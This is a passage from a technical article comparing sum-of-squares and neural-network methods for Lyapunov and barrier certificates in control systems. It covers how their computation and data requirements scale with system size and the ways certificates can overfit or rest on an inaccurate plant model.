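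It may therefore be possible to compute a degree-six certificate for a polynomial plant with twelve state variables. A neural controller makes the problem larger because every neuron becomes a variable. The discrete-time model that Detailleur and colleagues adopt from Korda includes the state, the neurons and the controller's outputs at both the current and next steps. A plant with 2 state variables and a controller with 100 neurons and 1 output therefore gives 2 × (2 + 100 + 1) = 206 variables. With d = 1, the Gram matrix has 207 rows, which is manageable. With d = 2, it has 21,528 rows and about 232 million distinct entries, and the solver has to match the coefficients of about 79 million monomials.

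So a large controller requires a low degree. Korda reports examples with up to 50 state variables and with networks of several hundred neurons and up to 30 layers, and the tests on random linear plants used degree two at most. For 50 state variables, 300 neurons and one output, the matrix would have 703 rows at d = 1 and 247,456 at d = 2. The quadratic-constraint method of Yin and colleagues, which allows only a quadratic V, needs 102 rows for the 100-neuron loop.

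### Sparse sums of squares

These counts assume that any variable may multiply any other in the proof. In a deep network, most pairs of neurons never appear in the same condition, because each layer receives only the outputs of the layer before it. A sparse SOS search replaces the single Gram matrix with several smaller ones, each for a group of variables that appear together.

Suppose the 100 neurons form ten layers of ten, and V depends only on the two state variables. The proof then needs one copy of the network and has 105 variables: the state, the neurons, the output and the next state. At d = 2 the full Gram matrix has 5,671 rows. The sparse search can instead use these groups:

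- nine groups that each contain the state and two neighbouring layers, with 22 variables and 276 rows each,
- one group that contains the state, the last layer, the output and the next state, with 15 variables and 136 rows.

The ten small matrices together have about 350,000 distinct entries, compared with 16 million in the large one. The state belongs to every group because the proof compares V at the next state, which the last layer outputs, with V at the current state, which enters the first layer.

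Adding a layer takes little extra computation in this scheme because it adds only another small matrix, but widening the layers makes the matrices larger. If the same 100 neurons form two layers of 50, one group contains 102 variables and needs 5,356 rows, so the scheme saves almost nothing. The small matrices also allow fewer identities, so a sparse search can fail at a degree where the full search would succeed. A V that multiplies neurons from all layers together would put them back into one group.

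### How the neural proof grows

A certificate network with n inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output has 64n + 4,289 parameters, so each extra state variable adds only 64. The verifier's work can grow much faster. If it must divide every axis into ten intervals before its bounds are conclusive, it has to check 10ⁿ boxes.

| State variables | Gram matrix rows, degree six | Weights and biases in the network | Boxes, ten per axis |
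|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4,417 | 100 |
| 6 | 84 | 4,673 | 1 million |
| 12 | 455 | 5,057 | 1 trillion |

Branch and bound needs fewer boxes than a uniform grid because it keeps boxes large wherever the inequality holds by a wide margin. It still needs small boxes where the margin is thin, often along the boundary of the certified set. That boundary has n − 1 dimensions, so covering it at the same resolution takes on the order of 10ⁿ⁻¹ boxes, which is still exponential in n.

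The controller's size matters less here than in the algebraic search because the verifier divides only the state space. For a two-state loop, the boxes are still two-dimensional even if the controller has 100 neurons. Extra neurons do make each bound slower to compute and often looser.

In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) write that the computation needed to verify a network typically grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their networks represent a value function, whose sublevel set should contain only states from which the controller can stay safe forever. In their experiments, checking a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours. They verify networks with a mixed-integer program, whose running time depends heavily on how many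 linear pieces the network has. To reduce the number of pieces, they train the network to activate similar neurons at neighbouring states. Training also becomes harder in many dimensions, because the last few violations occupy a tiny share of the space and random samples seldom hit them.

### The worst case

Detailleur and colleagues point out that deciding whether a closed loop is asymptotically stable is NP-hard in general, even if the controller has a single neuron. A polynomial-time algorithm that always decided this could also be used to solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. With only one neuron, the difficulty has to come from the plant, so shrinking the controller cannot remove it.

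This result applies to both methods. An algebraic search may have to keep raising the degree, and a verifier may have to keep splitting boxes. But the theorem concerns only the hardest cases, so measured times are a better guide to performance in practice.

### Measured proof times

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, timed the proof separately from the training. A control barrier function B requires only that some available input keeps the state inside the certified set. They compute linear bounds on B, its gradient and the system's dynamics, and divide the state space into simplices (triangles and their counterparts in higher dimensions) instead of boxes. Their six tests include a cart-pole with four state variables. They also ran dReal on the same tanh networks.

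| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | – |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | – |

Bound propagation proved all six certificates. Where dReal also finished, bound propagation was more than 300 times faster. Part of this gap may come from the graphics card, which processes many regions at once.

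Four of the networks are the same size, yet the number of regions ranges from about 1,400 to 3 million, so most of that range must come from the plant and how thin the margins are. The largest network, with 512 hidden neurons, needed only 9,142 regions but took about 16 milliseconds for each, compared with roughly one millisecond for the networks with two layers of 64. In these tests, a larger certificate mainly increased the time per region. The paper does not report how long the certificates took to train.

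*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, AAAI 2026) avoids loose bounds by treating ReLU networks exactly. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions on which it is linear, and N neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ of them. The algorithm only needs to check regions that the boundary passes through. If B ≥ 0 on the safe side and B = w · x + b in a region, then w · f(x) ≥ 0 must hold at every boundary state in that region. The algorithm finds one boundary region by repeatedly halving a line segment between a safe state and an unsafe one, then moves to neighbouring regions across shared faces. For nonlinear systems, it first searches each region for a violation, then uses dReal to try to prove that none exists.

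Ren and colleagues tested their method on 24 certificates, proving 17 and refuting the other seven. An earlier exact method, which also examines combinations of regions that meet at the boundary, crashed on six of the 24. The new method took about 20,000 seconds (presumably, since the results table gives no unit) to prove a certificate with 192 neurons for a system with three state variables, and about as long to prove one with only 20 neurons for a system with six. For a linear system with four state variables, tripling the network from 16 neurons to 48 multiplied the time by about 1,000.

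### Two orders of magnitude faster than what?

In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) report a speed-up of up to two orders of magnitude over an earlier neural method, not over sums of squares. The earlier method samples the state space uniformly, trains on the whole set and checks the certificate only at the end, whereas Peruffo and colleagues start with 500 or 1,000 samples and add counterexamples. The largest speed-up was on a three-state model of an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, where training and proof together took 20 seconds instead of 4,169. The smallest was about threefold.

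They also ran SOSTOOLS, a standard program for SOS problems, on their eight benchmarks. It found candidates for five of them in 8 to 26 seconds each, and in four of those cases it was faster than neural training. But rounding in the solver can invalidate an algebraic proof, so they checked the polynomials with Z3, with a limit of 60 seconds. Z3 confirmed one, refuted one and ran out of time on the other three. The neural loop produced proofs for all eight benchmarks. On the one benchmark where both methods succeeded, SOS took 12 seconds in total and the neural loop took 24.

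The three timeouts were on the largest systems, with four, six and eight state variables. From four to eight variables, neural training time rose only from 77 to 96 seconds, while Z3's time on the neural certificates rose from 0.17 to 75 seconds. This fits the general pattern, but it is weak evidence that neural methods can handle eight dimensions. The plants are linear, and the networks have two neurons with activations of degree one, so each neural certificate is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. For such a certificate, a formula gives the maximum of Ḃ over a ball without any search. As printed, the unsafe ball in the eight-variable test also lies outside the state space, because its centre is 5.7 from the origin and the state space has a radius of at most 4.

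Yang, Hu and colleagues find that most earlier methods for verified neural certificates work on systems with fewer than four state variables, or on special systems with four to eight state variables, where the state consists of one variable and its derivatives. They mention two exceptions with six state variables, a humanoid and a quadrotor, for which training took hours and the verified regions were small.

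Larger systems appear in the literature, but often without a proof. Li and colleagues, for example, only simulated a 12-state quadrotor. A simulation takes about the same amount of computation whether or not a proof would be feasible, so it provides little evidence about how large a system can be verified.

### Thousands of state variables

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) reports certificates for a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 787 seconds, and for a freeway traffic model with 1,000 state variables in 542 seconds. Both times include training and proof. The method works for monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. In the traffic model, adding cars to one section of road does not reduce the number anywhere else.

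For example, suppose a system has n state variables, and at each step every variable becomes 0.9 times the average of all of them. The variables start between 0 and 0.2, and the system is unsafe if any of them reaches 0.9. Consider the box where every variable is between 0 and 0.8. Increasing a variable never lowers the next state, so every state in the box leads to one at or below the successor of the corner (0.8, …, 0.8), which is (0.72, …, 0.72). Evaluating the update once, at that corner, therefore proves that no trajectory leaves the box, whether n is 2 or 13,659. Another n evaluations, one for each variable that could be too large, prove that B, the largest of the variables, is at least 0.9 on the unsafe states.

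Alavi and colleagues do the same with a network built so that B never decreases when a state variable increases. They divide the state space into cells and train B only on the cells' upper and lower corners. If B satisfies the conditions at the corners, monotonicity extends them to every state in the cells, so zero training loss proves that B is valid, which it does not in ordinary certificate training. They also prove that every safe monotone system has a monotone certificate if raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe.

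The number of simulator calls grows linearly with n under their assumptions, one of which is that the number of cells does not depend on n. That assumption can be hard to meet. The traffic model with only two state variables needed 103,000 cells when the condition covered a single step. For the model with 1,000 state variables, they let the condition cover 50,000 steps at once, and 151,001 samples were enough.

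On a population model, their method took 5 seconds for two species and 10 seconds for 100 species. Fossil 2.0, a general counterexample-guided tool, took 48 seconds for two species and did not converge within 12 hours for three. They did not test a sum-of-squares (SOS) method.

Many controlled systems are not monotone. If a hanging pendulum swings further to the right, gravity pulls it back harder, so a larger angle leads to a smaller velocity. Alavi and colleagues consider the restriction mild because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which tracks an upper and a lower limit for each variable. But these limits can be far too loose. For the inward spiral from the first section, ẋ = −0.1x + y, ẏ = −x − 0.1y, if x and y start between −r and r, the embedding's upper limit on x grows at the rate −0.1r + r = 0.9r, and the other limits move outward equally fast. The limits therefore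 grow without end, although every trajectory approaches the origin.

When the system is monotone, the neural network may not be necessary either. If the initial states form a box, no trajectory can rise above the one simulated from the box's highest corner with every disturbance at its maximum. If that trajectory avoids the unsafe states and after some number of steps is no higher than where it began, the same argument repeats forever and the system is safe. Algebraic methods can also use monotonicity. For a stable linear monotone system with non-negative states, some weighted sum of the state variables is a Lyapunov function, and a linear program with one unknown per state variable can find the weights.

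## How much data does each method need?

A standard sum-of-squares (SOS) search uses no data, only the equation of motion with a value for every coefficient. Neural training uses sampled states, such as the 10,000 in the pendulum example. But if the equation is known, a computer can draw those states at random and calculate where each one leads, so producing them takes only computing time.

If the system's equation is unknown, someone has to run the real system and record what it does. Recording each trajectory takes time, wears the equipment, and may cause a crash. An engineer can fit a model to the recordings and then apply either method to it. Samari, Akbarzadeh and colleagues call this the indirect approach in *From a Single Trajectory to Safety Controller Synthesis* (2024). The algebraic method then needs data too, and its proof applies to the fitted model.

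Samples, whether computed or measured, always leave gaps. Any conclusion about the states in those gaps requires an assumption about the system, and the amount of data a method needs depends mostly on that assumption.

### Covering the state space

The certificate's condition has the form c(x) ≤ 0. If c is at most −δ at every sample and has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, then c is at most −δ + Lr at a distance r from a sample. This bound is zero or less when r ≤ δ/L, so the condition holds everywhere if every state lies within δ/L of a sample.

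If a box has sides of length 2, and L = 10 and δ = 0.1, every state must be within 0.01 of a sample. Each sample then covers a length of 0.02 along each axis, so each side needs 100 samples. That makes 10⁴ samples in two dimensions and 10¹² in six, as with the grid of starting states in the first section. A computer that checks a million states per second would need 12 days for the six-dimensional box. If an engineer instead had to place a real machine in each state and watch it for one second, the measurements would take over 30,000 years.

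These counts apply when distance is measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate. If L refers to straight-line distance, the corners of each grid cell are farther from its centre, so the spacing has to shrink to 2δ/(L√n) in n dimensions. The counts then rise to about 20,000 in two dimensions and 2 × 10¹⁴ in six. A polynomial certificate with the same δ and L would need the same grid as a network. Multiplying the certificate by ten doesn't reduce the count, because it multiplies both δ and L by ten.

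Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, save samples by using a coarser grid where the barrier function B is well below zero. Their samples satisfy B(x⁺) ≤ (1 − α)B(x) − δ. To prove that the set B ≤ 0 is forward invariant, it is enough to show that B(x⁺) ≤ (1 − a)B(x) at every state, where a is larger than α and at most 1. This is a weaker requirement when B is negative, and the difference grows as B falls. In a band of states where B is at most γ ≤ 0, every state only has to be within

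(δ + (a − α)|γ|) / (L_B L_f + (1 − a)L_B)

of a sample, where L_B and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of B and of the closed loop.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete tested this on a plant with two state variables and a barrier network with two layers of ten neurons. With a = 0.8, the formula allows a distance of about 0.004 near the edge of the set and 0.11 where B = −0.5. A uniform grid needed 2.06 million samples, and a grid with a different spacing in each of 11 bands needed 112,000. But the proof requires Lipschitz constants that are no smaller than the true ones. To estimate L_f, they suggest sampling many pairs of states and taking the largest ratio of the distance after one step to the distance before it. This can underestimate the true constant but never overestimate it, so the grid may be too coarse for the proof to hold.

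### Testing a fixed candidate on fresh samples

A statistical guarantee needs far fewer samples. Suppose we fix a candidate, then draw 10,000 independent states from the box and check the condition at each. If a fraction p of all states violate it, the probability that none of the samples does is (1 − p)^10,000, which is below 1% when p is above 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. So if no sample violates the condition, we have 99% confidence that p is at most about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. This bound does not depend on the number of state variables.

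The test needs samples that weren't used for training, because the calculation requires the candidate to be fixed before the samples are drawn. Training adjusts the network until it satisfies the condition at the training samples, and a large enough network could do so at all 10,000 training states while violating the condition almost everywhere else. For the same reason, an engineer who finds a violation in the test and retrains the network on it needs new samples for the next test.

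Even a valid bound on the violating fraction does not prove that a set is forward invariant. In a square with sides of length 2, a disc of radius 0.024 takes up about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the area. If that disc surrounds the equilibrium, every trajectory that converges must enter it. If the condition fails there, V could rise again, and in discrete time the state could jump out of the set. A violation at fewer than one state in 2,000 can thus affect every converging trajectory. In six dimensions, a region with the same fraction of the volume could be a cube whose sides are 28% as long as those of the box.

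Mulagaleti and Del Prete show that a Lipschitz constant can close this gap. If all the random samples satisfy the condition with margin δ, then the states that lack this margin probably take up little volume, and a small volume cannot contain a large ball. Every state therefore has a neighbour with the full margin, and the covering argument applies. But in high dimensions, a ball's volume shrinks very quickly as its radius decreases. For the box above, with straight-line distances and 99% confidence, the method needs about 235,000 samples in two dimensions and 4 × 10¹⁵ in six, more than a regular grid needs. These counts allow for the corners of the box, where only a small part of the ball lies inside. The paper's formula uses the volume of the whole ball, so it underestimates the number of samples needed near the edges.

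### Estimating the worst violation

Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, use random samples to estimate the highest value of V̇ instead of the fraction of states that violate the condition. Their method needs the equation of motion, because it follows the gradient of V̇. It has four steps:

1. Start many random walks in the region between two levels of V, and let them drift towards higher values of V̇.
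2. Divide the end points into blocks and keep only the highest V̇ in each block.
3. Fit these maxima with the distribution that extreme-value theory predicts for them, which has a finite upper end.
4. Repeat the fit on resampled maxima to get an upper confidence bound for that end.

If the bound is negative and the distribution fits the maxima well enough, the method accepts the region. A separate local proof has to cover the neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

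The confidence level holds only if the walks have run long enough to settle into their long-run distribution and the highest value of V̇ occurs at isolated peaks instead of along a ridge or plateau. If all the walks miss a narrow peak, the fitted distribution contains no information about it. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that a finite run generally can't confirm that the walks have explored enough, and call the result a "conditional statistical certificate".

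On the Van der Pol oscillator, an SOS proof covered 95% of the true region of attraction. Given the same polynomial, SCORE accepted 83% of the region with 99% confidence. With a simpler fitted candidate, it accepted 37%.

They also ran the method on a linear system with 500 state variables, at a nominal confidence level of 99.99%. Within the same ten-minute limit, SOS reached 20 variables, and networks checked by SMT solvers reached between two and ten. However, the matrix equation used earlier near an equilibrium gives an exact quadratic Lyapunov function for any stable linear system, and 500 variables is a routine size for it. The test therefore shows that the computation can run at that size, but not that it gives the right answer for a hard problem.

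The statistical fit also becomes more sensitive to error in high dimensions. Near a smooth peak in n dimensions, the share of samples within z of the maximum is proportional to z^(n/2). Halving z halves that share in two dimensions and divides it by 2²⁵⁰ in 500, so almost no samples come close to the maximum and the fit has to extrapolate. The upper end of the fitted distribution is μ − σ/ξ, where μ, σ and ξ describe its position, spread and shape. In theory ξ is −2/n, or −0.004 for n = 500, which puts the upper end 250σ above μ. A fitted value of −0.008 would put it only 125σ above μ. Zanotta and colleagues do not report how many samples they used.

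### Whole trajectories as samples

A small set of bad states can affect many trajectories, so sampling whole trajectories can make more sense. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) train networks on recorded trajectories of discrete-time systems, without needing the system's equations or a Lipschitz constant. They assume that the initial states are drawn independently from one distribution and that no single trajectory has positive probability. They bound, at a chosen confidence level, the probability ε that a new trajectory from the same distribution violates the certificate's conditions.

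The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, T. At each step, B may rise, but by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the initial states and its lowest value on the unsafe states. B therefore stays below that lowest unsafe value for all T steps.

Rickard and colleagues can use the training trajectories for the bound because they count how many of them determined the trained network. A compression set is a subset of the trajectories from which the training algorithm would have produced the same network. If 10 trajectories out of 1,000 are enough, the other 990 had no influence on the network and work much like fresh tests. The algorithm builds this set during training, adding a trajectory only when it would push the weights against the current direction of improvement. If some violations remain, the algorithm retrains without the trajectories in the set, but still counts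 those trajectories in the bound.

The experiment used a system with two state variables, 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps, and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵. The bound ε was 0.044 for a safety certificate, 0.026 for one that proves the system reaches a goal, and 0.035 for one that does both. Average training times ranged from two to four and a half hours, and none of the newly generated trajectories violated the conditions.

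Simpler methods would have given lower bounds in this test. Rickard and colleagues also checked the 1,000 trajectories directly for safety, without a certificate, which took six seconds and gave ε = 0.011. A certificate could instead be trained on 500 trajectories and tested on the other 500. If 500 were enough for training and none of the test trajectories failed, the fresh-sample formula would give ε = 0.023. The direct check's advantage grew when they enlarged the unsafe set so that about 1.3% of trajectories entered it. The direct check then gave a bound of 0.038, compared with 0.387 for the certificate. Rickard and colleagues value the certificate because it could later help to design a controller.

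The bound depends on the number of state variables only through the size of the compression set. For a system with eight state variables, ε was 0.019 after 0.3 seconds of training. Rickard and colleagues compare this with a method that Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues published in 2023, which samples pairs of a state and its successor. The older method gives the stronger guarantee that every trajectory is safe, but it relies on Lipschitz constants, and its data requirement grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a motor with two state variables, the older method needed 257,149 pairs to reach 99% confidence. With 1,000 trajectories, Rickard and colleagues obtained ε = 0.01 at the same confidence. A trajectory of 100 steps contains 100 pairs, so the difference in data is smaller than it looks. For a system with four state variables, even 10¹⁹ pairs would have given the older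 method a confidence of only about 10⁻³⁰.

Compression sets are useful for networks because training is nonconvex, so nobody knows beforehand how many trajectories will matter. Fitting a polynomial with a fixed template is convex, and in a convex problem with d unknowns, at most d samples determine the solution. A theorem that Marco Campi and Simone Garatti published in 2008 uses this to give a bound before anyone collects data, which is the basis of the scenario approach in control engineering. A quartic in two variables has 15 coefficients, so 1,000 trajectories would give a bound of about 0.037 at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵, if a quartic certificate exists. That is close to the results for the networks.

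Continuous time brings the Lipschitz constants back, because the condition could fail between two measurements. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, therefore require it to hold at the measured times with an extra margin

d = τM_f(M_B L_f + M_f L_B).

Here τ is the longest time between measurements, M_f and M_B are upper limits on the system's speed and on the size of B's gradient, and L_f and L_B are the Lipschitz constants of the equation of motion and of that gradient. Measuring twice as often halves the margin. It takes more measurements per trajectory but not more trajectories, so the exponential growth does not return. For a jet engine model with two state variables, 1,000 trajectories gave ε = 0.015 with 99% confidence. For a system with four state variables, 100 trajectories gave ε = 0.21 with 99.999% confidence.

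### When only the coefficients are unknown

A few measurements can be enough if engineers know the form of the equation. Suppose the next state is x⁺ = ax + bx³, with a and b unknown, and the system moves from 0.5 to 0.4625 and then to 0.42614. These two steps give two linear equations with the solution a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so the three recorded states determine how the system moves from every other state.

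Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use this idea to train neural certificates. They start with a dictionary, a list of functions that must include every term in the true equation and may include others. With N functions, they need at least N recorded steps, and the recorded values must vary enough for the linear equations to have a unique solution. For each of three systems with two state variables, they recorded a single trajectory of five to seven states. They then used the resulting model to compute 100 to 1,000 training states, and proved the certificates with the SMT solvers Z3 and dReal.

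Wooding and colleagues' certificates are also less strict than ordinary barrier functions. B may rise slightly in one step, as long as it is no higher after k steps than at the start and the unsafe level is high enough to leave room for these rises. They report that this usually reduced the number of retraining rounds.

Samari and colleagues do something similar with algebra. They assume that the next state is a combination of known monomials plus a multiple of the input, with unknown coefficients. They put the recorded states and inputs directly into an SOS program, without first fitting a model, and the program returns a quadratic barrier function and a controller. They recorded 15 steps each for a jet engine model with two state variables and the chaotic Lorenz system, which has three. The guarantee has no confidence level because the data are exact and contain no random error. For the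 jet engine, however, the guarantee depends on the assumption that the second state variable stays between −10 and 10, although the level set that confines the state extends to about ±35 in that variable.

Working directly from data, without identifying a model first, does not necessarily reduce the amount of data needed. Each equation of the jet engine model has ten unknown coefficients, nine for the monomials and one for the input. Fifteen steps of exact data would normally be enough to solve for all of them, and an ordinary SOS program could then use the resulting model.

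This method uses a dictionary instead of a Lipschitz constant. *Learning k-Inductive Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics Beyond Polynomials* (2024) describes the same substitution for another algebraic method. The dictionary reduces the data needed from hundreds of thousands of samples to a few, but only if it is complete and the measurements are exact. In the example above, rounding the three states to 0.5, 0.463 and 0.426 changes the solution for b from 0.1 to 0.17.

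Many equations fit the same noisy measurements. *Data-driven stabilization of polynomial systems using density functions* (Huang, Camlibel and colleagues, 2025) assumes a known limit on the noise and uses an SOS program to find one controller that works for every polynomial system compatible with the data. The program guarantees convergence from almost all initial states, and a separate check can establish asymptotic stability. If the noise is random instead of bounded, an SOS program can combine averages of the recorded data with the noise's known statistics, as in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025), but it then guarantees safety only with a certain probability.

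## What can make a certificate wrong, and does it overfit?

A certificate overfits if it satisfies its conditions at the training states but not at the states between them. Any function fitted to samples can do this, including a polynomial. A proof that covers the whole set of states rules this out, but it can still be wrong about the real plant because the plant model may be inaccurate, and the programs that find or check the proof round their numbers, which can also introduce errors.

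### Between the samples

Take ẋ = −x + x³ again, and suppose the training states are the multiples of 0.01 between −1 and 1. The candidate

V = x² + 0.01 sin²(50πx)

is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Its slope is V′ = 2x + ½π sin(100πx). At every multiple of 0.01 the sine is zero, so V̇ = −2x²(1 − x²), exactly as for V = x². All 198 nonzero samples therefore satisfy the decrease condition. At x = 0.015, however, the sine is −1 and V′ is about −1.54. The state is moving left, towards zero, so V increases. Over the whole interval, V increases at about a quarter of the states.

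The system does converge from all these states, so this false certificate supports a true claim about stability. The same certificate can also support a false claim about safety. Let the system start at x = 0.02, let the states from 0.009 to 0.011 be unsafe, and let B = V − 0.005. B is negative at the start, where V is 0.0004, and positive on the unsafe states, where V is at least 0.0098. B also falls at every nonzero sample, but the state still passes through the unsafe set on its way to zero.

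A finer grid is no protection, because replacing 50π with π/(2h) produces the same failure for any spacing h. Random test states work better here: twenty of them would expose this candidate with a probability above 99%. A candidate that fails in a few narrow gaps is harder to catch, and it doesn't take a network to produce one. The quartic

V = x⁴/4 − 1.01x³/3 + 0.1275075x²

is positive away from zero and gives

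−V̇ = x²(1 − x²)((x − 0.505)² − 0.00001).

The last factor is positive at every sample, including 0.50 and 0.51, but negative within about 0.003 of x = 0.505. A low degree limits how often a polynomial can fail. V̇ has degree six here, so it can change sign at most six times, while the sine example changes sign more than 150 times.

An algebraic search would never return this quartic with an exact proof. Such a proof would require −V̇ to equal an expression that is non-negative throughout the region, but −V̇ is negative at 0.505.

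### When the loss rewards something else

A certificate can also be wrong at the training samples themselves. Engineers usually want a large region of attraction, so they may add a loss term that rewards size. Dawson and colleagues warn that the network can then overfit to this term and violate the certificate's conditions.

A small calculation shows why this happens so easily. Suppose V = x² is fixed for the same system, and training chooses only the claimed region, |x| < r. For x > 0, the loss is the total violation inside the region minus a reward λr. V̇ is zero at x = 1 and grows gradually beyond it, so moving r slightly past 1 adds only about 2(r − 1)² to the violation, while the reward grows by λ(r − 1). The best r is therefore greater than 1 for every positive λ. With λ = 0.1 it is about 1.024, and every trajectory that starts between 1 and 1.024 diverges to infinity.

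Peruffo and colleagues found another way that training can lower the loss without improving the certificate. Their barrier function has to satisfy the condition on Ḃ only where B = 0, and a random sample almost never lands exactly there, so they applied this part of the loss to all samples in a belt around B = 0. Training sometimes shaped B so that the belt contained no samples, which removed the penalty. Changing the width of the belt didn't help. They replaced the penalty with a reward for samples in the belt at which Ḃ is negative, so that bringing samples into the belt lowers the loss.

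### How much a verifier fixes

A sound verifier rejects all these candidates, because it has to account for the states near 0.015, 0.505 or 1.01 as well as the samples. Overfitting then delays the certificate instead of producing a false guarantee. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) gives an idea of the delay. On a spacecraft docking task with four state variables, training and verification took between three and nine rounds, and one setting did not converge within 12 hours.

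Adding counterexamples to the training data can itself cause overfitting. Wang and colleagues gave counterexamples 100, 500 and 1,000 times the weight of ordinary samples. As the weight rose, the share of simulated runs that succeeded under the strongest disturbances fell from 45% to 35% and then 23%, which they said was "probably due to overfitting to the counterexamples". But the size of disturbance for which they could prove success hardly changed, so performance suffered only beyond the range covered by the proof.

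Training on guaranteed bounds instead of samples addresses the problem earlier. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* to bring the training objective closer to what the verifier later checks.

A certificate can pass verification and still be wrong if the proof rule is wrong. Peruffo and colleagues ask the solver for a state with B = 0 and Ḃ > 0, and accept B if none exists. This is the looser rule of Prajna and Jadbabaie, which wrongly accepted B = x³ in the first section. Networks with cubic activations, which Peruffo and colleagues allow, can represent that function. The rule can fail only where the gradient of B is zero on the boundary, so the flaw does not affect their certificates that are weighted sums of the state variables plus a constant.

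### When the model is wrong

Verification also doesn't check whether the equation describes the real plant. For ẋ = −x + αx³ with α = 1, V = x² proves convergence from every state with |x| < 1. If the real α is 1.5, states between 0.82 and 1 diverge to infinity, even though the proof for α = 1 covers them.

Both methods can cover a known range of errors. In an algebraic proof, the uncertain number becomes another variable:

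−V̇ = 2(1 − 1.5c)x² + 3x²(c − x²) + 2x⁴(1.5 − α).

If c is below ⅔, this one identity proves that V decreases on x² ≤ c, except at the equilibrium, for every α up to 1.5. However, each uncertain number requires an extra variable, which makes the semidefinite program (SDP) larger.

Wang and colleagues handle errors in a neural certificate V by requiring V to decrease at more than one possible next state. They consider discrete-time systems that must reach a goal set while avoiding an unsafe set. An ordinary certificate is at most β on the initial states and at least α > β on the unsafe states, and it falls by at least ε at every step from a state outside the goal with V ≤ β. The robust version requires V to be at least ε below its current value at every state within a distance δ of the predicted next state. Since V has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling forever, so the system must reach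 the goal. The system also cannot enter the unsafe set on the way, because V is higher there than at any initial state.

A Lipschitz constant connects the two versions. If V falls by ε between the current state and the predicted next one, and changes by at most L per unit of distance, it falls by at least ε − Lδ at any state within δ of the prediction. The certificate therefore still holds for every δ below ε/L. For example, let x⁺ = 0.5x and V = |x|, with the goal |x| ≤ 0.2. Outside the goal, V falls by more than 0.1, and L = 1, so the system still reaches the goal even if each step is off by slightly less than 0.1.

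Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training for robustness. One searches for the worst next state within δ and trains on that. Another adds Lδ to the decrease required at each sample. The last penalises a network when the product of its layers' matrix norms, which is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, exceeds a chosen limit. They then used the verifier Marabou to find the largest δ for which it could prove the robust conditions. The table gives the averages over five runs.

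| Training method | Pendulum | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0042 | 0.0086 |
| Worst next state | 0.0081 | 0.0124 |
| Larger required decrease | 0.0062 | 0.0154 |
| Limited Lipschitz constant | 0.0072 | 0.0163 |

The best five-run averages are about 1.9 times the ordinary ones. The abstract's figure of "up to 4.6 times" comes from a comparison in which the ordinary pendulum certificate tolerated only 0.0015 and the best robust one 0.0084. The ordinary result was unusually poor in that comparison, so the averages are the better guide.

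The proved margins are also small in physical terms. With the pendulum's constants as printed, full torque changes its angular velocity by 8 radians per second in one step. At a tenth of full torque, a motor 1% stronger than the model assumes would cause an error of 0.008, nearly as large as the best average margin.

Wang and colleagues' Lipschitz argument has a gap at the edge of the unsafe set. They assign V a fixed high value on all unsafe states instead of training the network there, so V jumps at the edge and has no finite Lipschitz constant. A small disturbance could then push the state into the unsafe set even if the network's own Lipschitz constant is small. The margins in the table don't depend on this argument, because Marabou checked the robust conditions directly.

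In simulation, even the ordinary controllers always succeeded under random disturbances of up to 0.05 at every step. Disturbances chosen to raise V as much as possible were far more damaging. At a strength of 0.05, the ordinary docking controller succeeded in 34% of runs, the one trained on the worst next states within 0.01 in 17%, and the one with a limited Lipschitz constant in 83%. The controller trained on worst cases had apparently overfitted to the disturbance size used in training.

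The value of δ still has to come from knowledge of the plant. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that no controller is robust to unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary size. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat only errors in the state, and leave errors in the dynamics, observations and controller output to future work. Such errors are covered only if they never move the next state by more than δ.

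An engineer can measure the difference between the model and the plant and correct for it, instead of preparing for every error within a bound. Dawson and colleagues describe a simulated walking robot with 14 state variables whose controller learned how changes in the mass and inertia of its limbs affected the certificate's rate of change. This can be less conservative, but the result is a proof only if someone also bounds the error that remains after learning.

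### When the identity is only approximate

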